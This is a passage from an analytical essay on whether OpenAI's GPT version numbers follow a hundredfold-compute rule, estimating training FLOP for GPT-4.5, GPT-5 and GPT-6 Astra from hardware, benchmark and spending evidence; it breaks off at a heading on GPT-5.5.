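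Karpathy's figure is harder to weigh. He had access to the model for a few days before release and may have heard the number from OpenAI, but he may also have inferred it from the name, which would make it no evidence for the rule. tmychow also treats the tenfold increase as known. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports outside guesses of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, but these do little to show whether compute grew tenfold or threefold. If the active parameters grew in proportion, a tenfold increase would require roughly 47 to 59 trillion training tokens and a threefold increase 14 to 18 trillion. OpenAI could have reached either total by repeating some of its data.

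The hardware estimate has its own weaknesses, and they don't all point the same way:

- OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. If some of the chips were outside Goodyear, an estimate based on that site is too low. If "clusters" just means separate buildings on the same campus, nothing changes.
- OpenAI mentioned low-precision training in its launch video. If it did the whole run in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the total could be up to twice as high.
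- Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, examines them and restarts them. Idle time between May and September would lower the total, as would any work that the team discarded.

The hardware evidence still deserves more weight than a figure inferred from test scores. A reasonable central guess is 2e26 FLOP, or ten times GPT-4, though it could be off by a factor of two or three either way. The half step in the name fits a tenfold increase well, but it would also fit a fivefold or twentyfold one, so we can't tell from this estimate how strictly OpenAI applied the rule.

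### Whether Orion was meant to be GPT-5

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 Orion internally. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed a broad enough jump in ability to justify the name. On this account, OpenAI chose "4.5" late, to lower expectations. Epoch AI also considers it likely that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5, though it says so only in a note and gives no source.

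Circumstantial evidence supports this view. The staff said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, as one would expect of the next flagship. Many people outside the company had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

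The size of the cluster is the strongest evidence on the other side. Under the rule, GPT-5 would have needed about 2.1e27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take around 20 months to do that much computation, or 10 months if 8-bit training doubled their speed. OpenAI's staff said they knew a big new cluster was coming when they started the project, and they described having a tenfold goal from the outset. After the release, they still used GPT numbers as a scale for pre-training, at one point discussing whether existing methods could reach a "GPT-5.5".

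Both sides have an interest in their version. Chen was promoting a product on launch day, when saying that a half step was always the plan was a much better answer than saying the model wasn't good enough. The staff described their original goal two years after the fact. Kahn's sources are anonymous, and they may be remembering the hopes of one part of the company.

The two accounts can both be true. A research team can plan a tenfold run while executives hope the result will be good enough to sell as GPT-5. OpenAI may also have planned a longer run and cut it short, although no public evidence shows this. OpenAI probably settled the approximate size of the run in 2023, and at least some people there expected to call the result GPT-5. When the results didn't justify that name, the company probably fell back on the hundredfold convention, under which a tenfold increase in compute made the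 model GPT-4.5.

Kahn and Chen even disagree about what the name means. Kahn takes "4.5" to mean an incremental improvement in capabilities, not an order-of-magnitude jump. Chen uses it to mean an order of magnitude, but is talking mostly about what went into the model. A reader who knew only the version number couldn't tell which was meant.

Before it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI had already assigned the name GPT-5 to a different system. In a roadmap of 12 February 2025, which Thompson reproduces, the company said that GPT-4.5 would be its last model without chain-of-thought reasoning, and that GPT-5 would be a system combining many of its technologies, including the reasoning model o3. The company didn't mention the size of any training run in that description of GPT-5.

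### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, then its standard chat model, and with the small reasoning model o3-mini.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
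| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by a lot on factual knowledge and only slightly on multilingual questions. Its rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, which was far cheaper, did much better at mathematics and at fixing bugs. Larger pre-training runs seem to help most with factual knowledge, and reasoning training with problems that take many steps. OpenAI's launch post similarly describes pre-training and reasoning as two separate axes for scaling.

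People's preferences moved less than the knowledge scores did. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. (Chen gave slightly rosier figures in his interview, 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work.)

Karpathy ran a more informal test. He posted unlabelled pairs of answers to five prompts, one answer from each model, and asked people to vote. According to Willison, GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was worse. If voters had a 60% chance of preferring GPT-4.5 in each round, it would still lose at least four of the five about 9% of the time. The result does suggest that ordinary readers found the improvement hard to see. Karpathy himself thought everything was a little better, in ways that were difficult to point to. He said he had felt the same two years earlier, at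 a hackathon where people tried to find prompts that showed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

His comparison is between two half steps of about the same size. If GPT-4 also seemed only slightly better than GPT-3.5 in side-by-side tests, a muted first impression of GPT-4.5 doesn't show that more compute had stopped improving the models. But tmychow recalls GPT-4 as an obvious leap, with far higher scores than GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks and a launch demonstration in which it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. No demonstration of GPT-4.5 had a similar effect.

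tmychow also tried to work out how good GPT-4.5 should have been. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, their training methods were probably similar, and most of the difference between their scores should come from pre-training compute. tmychow fitted a curve to the eight models and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on the curve or above it. Chen likewise told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was seeing the same returns to scale as before.

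That result depends on the assumed tenfold increase in compute. If the increase was smaller, GPT-4.5 beat the trend by more, and if GPT-4.5 used 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, it may have fallen short. The extrapolation is also long, because the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8e25 FLOP, less than a sixth of what tmychow assumes for GPT-4.5. A commenter on the article also points out that post-training has become more effective and more focused on popular tests, so it is very hard to tell how much of a score comes from pre-training without access to the base models.

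This result seems to contradict Epoch's imputed figure. tmychow finds that GPT-4.5's scores fit a model trained with about 2.5e26 FLOP, while Epoch infers 6.4e25 from them, about a quarter as much. The choice of reference models could explain the difference. Epoch's were all at least as efficient as Llama 3, and some were more so. If they typically needed a quarter of the compute that Llama 3 would have needed for the same score, both estimates are right. GPT-4.5 would then be a very large model that used its compute about as efficiently as Llama 3 did, and less efficiently than the best models of its time. This is speculative, but it would explain why a model could be "on trend" and still disappoint.

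### GPT-4o as the point of comparison

A common defence of GPT-4.5 is that people compared it with the wrong model. The half step in its name is measured from the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. By February 2025 almost nobody was using that model, so users judged GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o, which had come out in between and was better than GPT-4 at most things.

GPT-4o probably also used more training compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI imputes 3.8e25 FLOP, 1.8 times GPT-4's total, though its cost estimate allows for anything from 1e25 to 5e25. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1e26 FLOP, it used about 5.5 times as much as GPT-4o, which would justify a step of 0.37 rather than 0.5. If the imputed figures for both models are right, the ratio is only 1.7 and the step is 0.11. In either case, compute grew by less than a half step, while people expected a full step's worth of progress, or at least something on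 the scale of GPT-4's debut.

The defence is good as far as compute goes, although OpenAI invited the comparison with GPT-4o. Its launch tables contain no figures for the original GPT-4, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the model as "Building on GPT-4o". A comparison with the original GPT-4 would also overstate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, because GPT-4.5 had two more years of improvements in data and post-training. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 comes closer to measuring the effect of scale alone. Both models have the same training cut-off date, October 2023.

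Customers objected to the price. According to Willison, GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as GPT-4o. It was also slow, taking almost two minutes to produce one simple drawing. OpenAI said at launch that it wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers, and about six weeks later it announced that it would stop.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a newer model for developers that Epoch AI describes as performing better than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI numbered its models by release date or test scores, GPT-4.1 would have a number above 4.5. The lower number makes more sense if it reflects the size of the pre-training run, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute.

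## GPT-5: a full step on less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5. Under the hundredfold convention, a full step up from GPT-4 would have required about 2.1e27 FLOP, and a half step up from GPT-4.5 almost the same amount. Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5 is 5e25 FLOP, and the true total is probably under 1e26. The median is about a quarter of the 2e26 FLOP that GPT-4.5 probably used. It is 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, which would justify a version step of 0.19 and the name GPT-4.2.

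Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5, though it calls the exact figures uncertain.

### Rebuilding the estimate

The estimate adds reinforcement learning to pre-training, and assumes that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pre-training did. If r is that fraction, then

total compute = pre-training compute × (1 + r)

and the total is between 1.1 and 3 times the pre-training compute. Working backwards from a total of 5e25, pre-training took between 1.7e25 and 4.5e25 FLOP. The middle of the assumed range, on a logarithmic scale, is r = 0.45, which gives about 3.5e25. OpenAI has published neither the size of the model nor the amount of data, but one combination that would produce this figure is 100 billion active parameters and 58 trillion tokens:

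6 × 1e11 × 5.8e13 ≈ 3.5e25 FLOP

This is close to the 3.8e25 FLOP that Epoch imputes to GPT-4o. The similarity is plausible because OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* presents GPT-5's fast model as the successor to GPT-4o, although it doesn't say whether the two share a base model.

The range for reinforcement learning is so wide because developers publish very little about it. One of the few reference points is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with test scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's reasoning training took about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch implies that o3 used ten times as much reasoning training as o1. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord infers another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 needs about three times as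 many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on programming and science tests. He found the same gap between o1 and o3.

If o1 used as much reasoning training as R1, multiplying by these two factors of ten gives 6e25 FLOP for GPT-5's reinforcement learning. Adding 3.5e25 for pre-training brings the total to 9.5e25, just under Epoch's rough ceiling. This estimate could easily be wrong. Epoch thinks o1 was probably a larger model than R1, which would raise the figure, and OpenAI may have trained o1 more or less efficiently than DeepSeek trained R1.

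Ord also gives an example in which o3's reinforcement learning used 10% as much compute as its pre-training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would make the two phases equal in GPT-5, for a total of about 7e25. He doubts that OpenAI had quite reached that point by November 2025, but thinks it was close. Epoch's median may therefore be slightly low, and 7e25 is about as defensible as 5e25, though both are far below 2e27.

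### How wrong the estimate would have to be

GPT-5 would need to have used 42 times Epoch's median estimate of its training compute to fit the hundredfold rule. The table shows how close it comes under some more generous assumptions.

| Assumption about GPT-5 | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 | Step under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's median | 5e25 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Epoch's rough ceiling | 1e26 | 4.8 | 0.34 |
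| Epoch's median, plus all of GPT-4.5's training | 2.5e26 | 12 | 0.54 |
| Very long training on an enormous dataset | 1e27 | 48 | 0.84 |
| What the rule requires | 2.1e27 | 100 | 1 |

The third row covers the possibility that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5. Even the most generous treatment, which counts all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5, yields only a half step.

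The fourth row comes from a commenter on *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, who estimated how much compute GPT-5 could have used. In this scenario, pre-training a model with 250 billion active parameters on 310 trillion tokens takes about 5e26 FLOP, and reinforcement learning then takes the same amount of chip time. The total reaches 1e27 FLOP only if reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pre-training. It usually doesn't, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training at two smaller Chinese developers. With a gap of that size, the scenario's total is about 7e26 FLOP.

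The hardware doesn't rule this scenario out, since 100,000 H100s could finish the pre-training in about 73 days using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. But the commenter calls the token count unlikely because it is 24 times GPT-4's and would mean repeating the available text several times. The commenter's cost estimate of around $1 billion is another reason for doubt. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its 2024 compute budget on the final training runs of all its released models.

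GPT-4's total is uncertain too. If it was 8.2e24 FLOP, the bottom of Epoch's 90% range, the commenter's scenario would be 122 times GPT-4. A hundredfold increase is therefore possible, but only with extreme values for both models. With the same low figure for GPT-4 and Epoch's ceiling for GPT-5, the ratio is 12.

The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 has a smaller margin. If GPT-4.5 used only the 6.4e25 FLOP that Epoch estimates from its test scores, GPT-5 could easily have used the same amount, or it could have used more. The hardware evidence is better, and it puts GPT-4.5 at 1.2e26 FLOP or more, above the ceiling for GPT-5. Epoch's judgment that GPT-5 "very likely" used less compute seems about right.

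### Trading pre-training for reasoning training

According to Epoch AI, training compute fell mainly because OpenAI had found a better use for it in post-training. When post-training uses a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. Tripling it did little for a model before reasoning training, but Epoch argues that reasoning training made it at least as useful as tripling pre-training.

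Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well overall.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of GPT-5's budget. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million buys about 1.4e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5, 5e25 FLOP, would cost about $70 million at the same rates. If both figures are roughly right, OpenAI spent about three times what it needed to match GPT-4.5 and used the extra money to surpass it.

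The tenfold saving comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares reasoning models with the ordinary models they were probably built on. Epoch used the same kind of curve as in benchmark imputation to find how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It then divided that figure by the training compute of the model the reasoning model was built on.

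On GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored as well as a version of GPT-4o with roughly nine times the training compute. Comparisons that included other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

That range is as wide as a full version step, and the study lists several reasons for caution. The most important for GPT-5 is that reasoning models do better partly because of their training and partly because they write much more before they answer. Epoch compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that training and longer thinking, which multiplied the length of the output by 10 to 20, contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, reasoning training is equivalent to only about three times as much pre-training, and the developer has to supply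 the rest as extra compute every time someone uses the model.

Substituting reasoning training for some pre-training also works much better for some skills than others. Reasoning models improved a lot at mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but barely improved at guessing where a photograph was taken. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch looked at showed essentially no improvement. A smaller model with more reasoning training could therefore beat GPT-4.5 at coding but still lack some of what GPT-4.5 gained from its larger pre-training run.

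Ord is more pessimistic about the gains from further reinforcement learning. He calculates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a competition mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more compute when the model is used, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He combines this with older research on the trade-off between compute for training and compute for use, and makes an educated guess that matching one GPT-sized step in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. By that estimate, tripling reinforcement learning has the same effect as multiplying pre-training by only about 1.4, compared with three or more in Epoch's account.

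The disagreement hardly matters for GPT-5, because a gain equivalent to 1.4 times the pre-training is still large if it takes only 2% more compute. It matters more for how long reinforcement learning can keep producing gains with so little extra compute. Once the two phases are the same size, as they may nearly have been in GPT-5, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch also thinks the period of scaling reinforcement learning with little extra compute was close to its end, and expects GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

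OpenAI had already pre-trained GPT-4.5 but didn't apply the new techniques to it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't have done so in time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a huge number of attempts, and each attempt costs about five times as much on a model with five times the active parameters. Developers also need many test runs to find out which problems and rewards work, and these are slower and more expensive on a large model. The training problems also take time to design and collect.

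OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and GPT-5 was already later than many people had expected. Epoch suggests that OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as much as its experiments and data allowed. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much this influenced the decision, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

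OpenAI has not confirmed this outsider's reconstruction, but it fits what the company said at the time. According to a second-hand quotation in *GPT 5*, a page that tracks the model, chief executive Sam Altman said in early February 2025 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the era of pre-training, while GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning.

### Too few chips for a hundredfold run

OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5 on a hundred times GPT-4's compute by August 2025. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as the A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, so a run that size would need some 800,000 H100s for about three months. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025.

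Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a later and even lower estimate, that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. At 40% utilisation, that entire fleet would have taken more than five months to perform 2.1e27 operations, leaving nothing for ChatGPT or experiments. Training in 8-bit numbers could have halved the time.

Transformer also discusses a run of 1e27 FLOP, about half of what the rule requires. You thought this would take at least 200,000 chips, and Transformer estimates that it would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which you said "would be pretty irresponsible". Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference (running finished models for users), so a run of that size would have taken nearly all the rest. Probably only xAI had a single data centre large enough, so OpenAI would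 also have had to spread the run over several sites, which is less efficient.

The shortage is a good explanation for why there was no hundredfold run, but not for why GPT-5's run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 5e25 operations in about two weeks. Even if the reinforcement learning ran at only 10% utilisation, the whole job would take about a month. OpenAI had enough machines to train GPT-5 at GPT-4.5's scale but, if Epoch is right, lacked the time and spare compute to work out how to do it well.

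The constraint was also temporary. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Half of those could have done the hundredfold run in about ten weeks.

### A name for a system

The February 2025 roadmap had already changed what the name GPT-5 referred to by making it a system. In the text, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman set out to "unify o-series models and GPT-series models". Until then, OpenAI had sold its reasoning models and its ordinary chat models under different names, and users chose between them from a menu. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*, reported the plan mainly as a promise to get rid of that menu, which Altman said the company hated as much as its customers did.

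The roadmap allowed for a huge new base model but no longer required one. OpenAI could have met the description by adding software that chose between GPT-4o and o3, without any new pre-training. When asked when GPT-5 would arrive, Altman said "months". A run of 2e27 FLOP would have been hard to finish in that time with the chips OpenAI had in February 2025.

OpenAI had intended to release o3 only as part of GPT-5, but in April Altman announced that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, would come out separately and that GPT-5 would follow a few months later. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans*, he said that combining everything had been harder than expected, that the company wanted enough capacity to meet demand, and that it could make GPT-5 much better than originally planned.

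GPT-5 as released kept the structure described in the roadmap. OpenAI calls it "a unified system" with three main parts: a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI names the two large models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking and treats them as successors to GPT-4o and o3 respectively. There are also two "mini" models and a "nano" model. A "pro" setting runs the reasoning model several times in parallel, which uses more compute for each answer but requires no further training.

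The name GPT-3 referred to one base model, so it had a single compute figure. GPT-5 covers at least five models, and the formula for the convention doesn't specify which of them to count. Adding them up wouldn't change the result much. If the two large models came from separate runs of 5e25 FLOP each, and the small ones used relatively little compute, the sum would be a little over 1e26 FLOP, or about five times GPT-4's compute. If the two large models share a base model, the sum is smaller.

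The name *GPT-5* also covers things that training FLOP doesn't measure. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the series, argues that OpenAI deliberately makes the definition of a model unclear by presenting routing, safety methods and the choice of reasoning effort as part of the model. OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use the product, such as when they switch models by hand. Improving the router could make GPT-5 noticeably better without any change to the large models.

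OpenAI said it planned to merge these parts into a single model in the near future. That would make it clearer which model the number refers to, but wouldn't by itself restore a link between the number and the size of the pre-training run.

### Counting the experiments as well

The strongest objection to calling GPT-5 a smaller effort than GPT-4.5 is that the final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI itself thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

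Even the 2024 figure is uncertain. It combines $3 billion for training models with $1 billion of "research compute amortization". Amortisation spreads a cost over several years, so Epoch assumed a two-year period and counted $2 billion of actual research spending. A four-year period would make research spending $4 billion and the 2024 total $7 billion. Total spending would still have grown, but 1.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold.

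The increase in spending also fits Epoch's account of why the final run was small. If reasoning training needs a lot of trial and error, a company that relies on it will use more compute for experiments and less for the run that produces the released model. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the two Chinese companies whose accounts were disclosed when they went public. They warn that these shares of spending don't match shares of FLOP, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

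Counting all development compute, including experiments, therefore probably puts GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. It gives weaker support to the hundredfold rule, because GPT-4's experiments then have to count as well. As a rough comparison, GPT-4's final run used 25,000 A100s for 90 days, equal to about 18 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, $9 billion for a year of research buys 4.5 billion H100-hours, which is 250 times as much. But the GPT-4 figure leaves out its experiments. If the final run was 10% of GPT-4's development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the ratio falls to 25, a version step of 0.7. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the ratio is 57. It reaches 100 only if the final run made up 40% of GPT-4's development compute.

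Even these ratios are biased in the rule's favor, because they attribute all of OpenAI's 2025 research and training to GPT-5. The company released GPT-5 in August and spent part of that year's budget on later models and on other products, such as its video generator Sora. Some experiments also inform several models, and outsiders have no good way to divide their cost between GPT-5 and its successors.

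## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6: larger runs in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, and this time it discussed the size of the training run. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, told reporters that the run was the company's largest "by far" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He said OpenAI had pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for the first time. A spokesperson called Astra "a very large model".

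OpenAI did not publish a FLOP total, a parameter count or the length of the run. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pre-train and how big it was. Brockman said the company wasn't talking about "internal details and architectures", but gave a figure of 100,000 GPUs. According to Brockman, this was OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs anywhere, not just in Texas. If so, GPT-4.5's run used at most 100,000 chips, the top of Epoch's range.

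OpenAI did answer the question about pre-training in a filing required by the European Union's AI Act. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" and that its training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The token figure helps little in estimating compute because it is just the top band on the form. Kieran Maynard, who compares these filings, notes that the band has no upper limit and also contains an open model with three billion parameters.

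There seems to be no published research estimate of training compute for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 or its successor GPT-6.2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists ten publications from 4 November to 3 December 2026. One tests GPT-6.2 on office tasks, but none is about the size of these runs. An Epoch AI overview that links to data from July 2026 lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

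### Estimating GPT-6 from its chips

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". OpenAI's own statements show that the number refers to GPUs. The article interprets it as 100,000 server racks, which would hold over seven million GPUs at 72 per rack.

A GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 2.5 times that of an H100. Outsiders don't know the utilisation or the duration, so the calculation below is an illustration and not an estimate based on evidence for every input. It assumes 40% utilisation and 90 days:

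100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 8e26 FLOP

That is about 37 times GPT-4's total, 16 times Epoch's median for GPT-5, and four times the central guess for GPT-4.5. One site could realistically supply that much compute. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could do around 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took.

The duration of the run is the hardest input to estimate. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026) puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pre-training around July, without giving a source for either date. The dates of the training data suggest that at least part of the run came later in that period. According to OpenAI's filing, its web crawl continued until about May 2026, and Artificial Analysis gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. OpenAI was demonstrating Astra to officials in Washington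 in the last week of July. The run therefore lasted three months at most if OpenAI collected all the pre-training data before starting, but it could have lasted six months or more if OpenAI added newer data along the way.

Altman said on 12 March that OpenAI was using the Texas site to train what he hoped would be the world's best model. Thompson thinks he meant GPT-6, which would be evidence for the longer run. But OpenAI was also finishing GPT-5.5 that month, so Altman could have meant that model.

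The table varies the run length, the utilisation and the number format while keeping the number of GPUs at 100,000.

| Days | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to GPT-4 | Ratio to GPT-5 | Step from GPT-4 under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 16-bit | 1.9e26 | 9 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 30% | 16-bit | 3.9e26 | 19 | 8 | 0.63 |
| 90 | 40% | 16-bit | 7.8e26 | 37 | 16 | 0.78 |
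| 90 | 40% | 8-bit | 1.6e27 | 74 | 31 | 0.93 |
| 180 | 40% | 8-bit | 3.1e27 | 148 | 62 | 1.09 |

The 15% in the first row is the bottom of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training at the Chinese developers it studied. OpenAI probably did better, though a first run on a new type of system at this scale may have had many interruptions. The last row is realistic only if everything went well for half a year. A range of 4e26 to 1.6e27 seems reasonable, but the real uncertainty is somewhat wider because "more than 100,000" is vague.

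These figures cover pre-training only. Thompson reports that OpenAI paused Astra's reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August, which leaves perhaps a month of reinforcement learning between the end of pre-training and the release. A month on the same 100,000 GPUs, at the 5% to 20% utilisation that Epoch assumes for reinforcement learning, would add 3e25 to 1.3e26 FLOP, or 4% to 17% of the central figure. OpenAI may have used more chips or started reinforcement learning on an earlier version of the model, but the added compute would have to be several times larger to change the comparison much.

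### Two targets under the rule

The hundredfold convention gives different targets for GPT-6 depending on the starting point. Two steps up from GPT-4 would take 2.1e29 FLOP, while one step up from Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5 would take 5e27 FLOP. The targets differ by a factor of 42 because GPT-5 fell short of the convention by that much.

At 40% utilisation, the Texas cluster performs about 1e20 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. It would need 67 years to reach the first target and 19 months to reach the second. Training in 8-bit numbers would halve both times, cutting the second to between nine and ten months. Epoch AI argues that there are economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, so even the second, lower target was barely practical for OpenAI on this cluster.

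Astra probably used about a sixth of the compute in the lower target. This is much closer to the 2.1e27 FLOP that the rule required for GPT-5, and a long run or 8-bit training would have brought it close to or above that figure. Measured from GPT-4, the central estimate corresponds to the name GPT-4.8.

Huang said there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. If those are also GB200s, they could do the 5e27 run in under five months. The 2.1e29 run would still take almost 17 years.

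### Why Astra became GPT-6

Thompson quotes The Information, which reported on 1 August 2026, a month before the release, that OpenAI hadn't decided whether Astra would be GPT-6 or another model in the GPT-5 series, such as GPT-5.7.

By that date, an internal version of Astra had already solved open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI must have done most or all of the pre-training. Under the rule, the name GPT-5.7 would mean 1.6 times the compute of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 would mean 6.3 times. OpenAI knew how much compute it had used, so if it had been following the rule even loosely, it would have had little reason to hesitate between the two names.

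The report relies on anonymous sources, and people only briefed on the plans may not have known about a decision made elsewhere in the company. Its account still fits how OpenAI presented the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "A new generation of intelligence" and credits large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Brockman described it as a "generational leap", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). He told Stratechery that it was mainly a model release rather than a product release, and stressed that the model was qualitatively more capable, above all at operating a computer.

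Nobody at OpenAI appears to have said that the training run was large enough to justify the number, as Chen more or less said about GPT-4.5. The size of the run may still have mattered, because a company that has just finished its largest run by a wide margin has good reason to want a new whole number, and probably has a model good enough to merit one. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but it does suggest that OpenAI chose the name after seeing the results.

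### Epoch's forecast for GPT-6

On 26 September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction was almost certainly correct. Astra's 100,000 GB200s have the 16-bit speed of 250,000 H100s, which is 2.5 to 6 times the cluster that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. At 40% utilisation, they would reach 2e26 FLOP, the central guess for GPT-4.5, after 23 days, and 5.7e26, the top of the hardware range, after 66 days. Even at 15% utilisation, they would reach the central guess after about two months. Clark's statement that this was OpenAI's largest run also supports the prediction.

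Epoch gave no percentage, so its forecast can't be scored numerically. The forecast was fairly safe, since OpenAI was about to get far more chips. But GPT-5 had just broken the pattern of growth in training compute, and Epoch listed reasons runs might stay small, such as a shortage of good pre-training data or reinforcement learning environments.

Epoch's reasons are harder to grade than its conclusion. The first was that new data centres, including the Texas site, would give OpenAI much more compute, and OpenAI did train Astra at that site. The second was that OpenAI would soon be unable to scale post-training cheaply. This remains untested because OpenAI hasn't published how it split compute between pre-training and post-training. If the figures above are roughly right, most of the growth in Astra's training compute came from pre-training. Epoch had said in a note that the growth could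 come from either phase.

Epoch's use of "GPT-6" is also somewhat ambiguous, because it put the name in quotation marks and used it for OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI released several flagships before it used the number 6. It is much less clear whether any of those used more compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5.5 is the best candidate.

### GPT-5.5 as a half step

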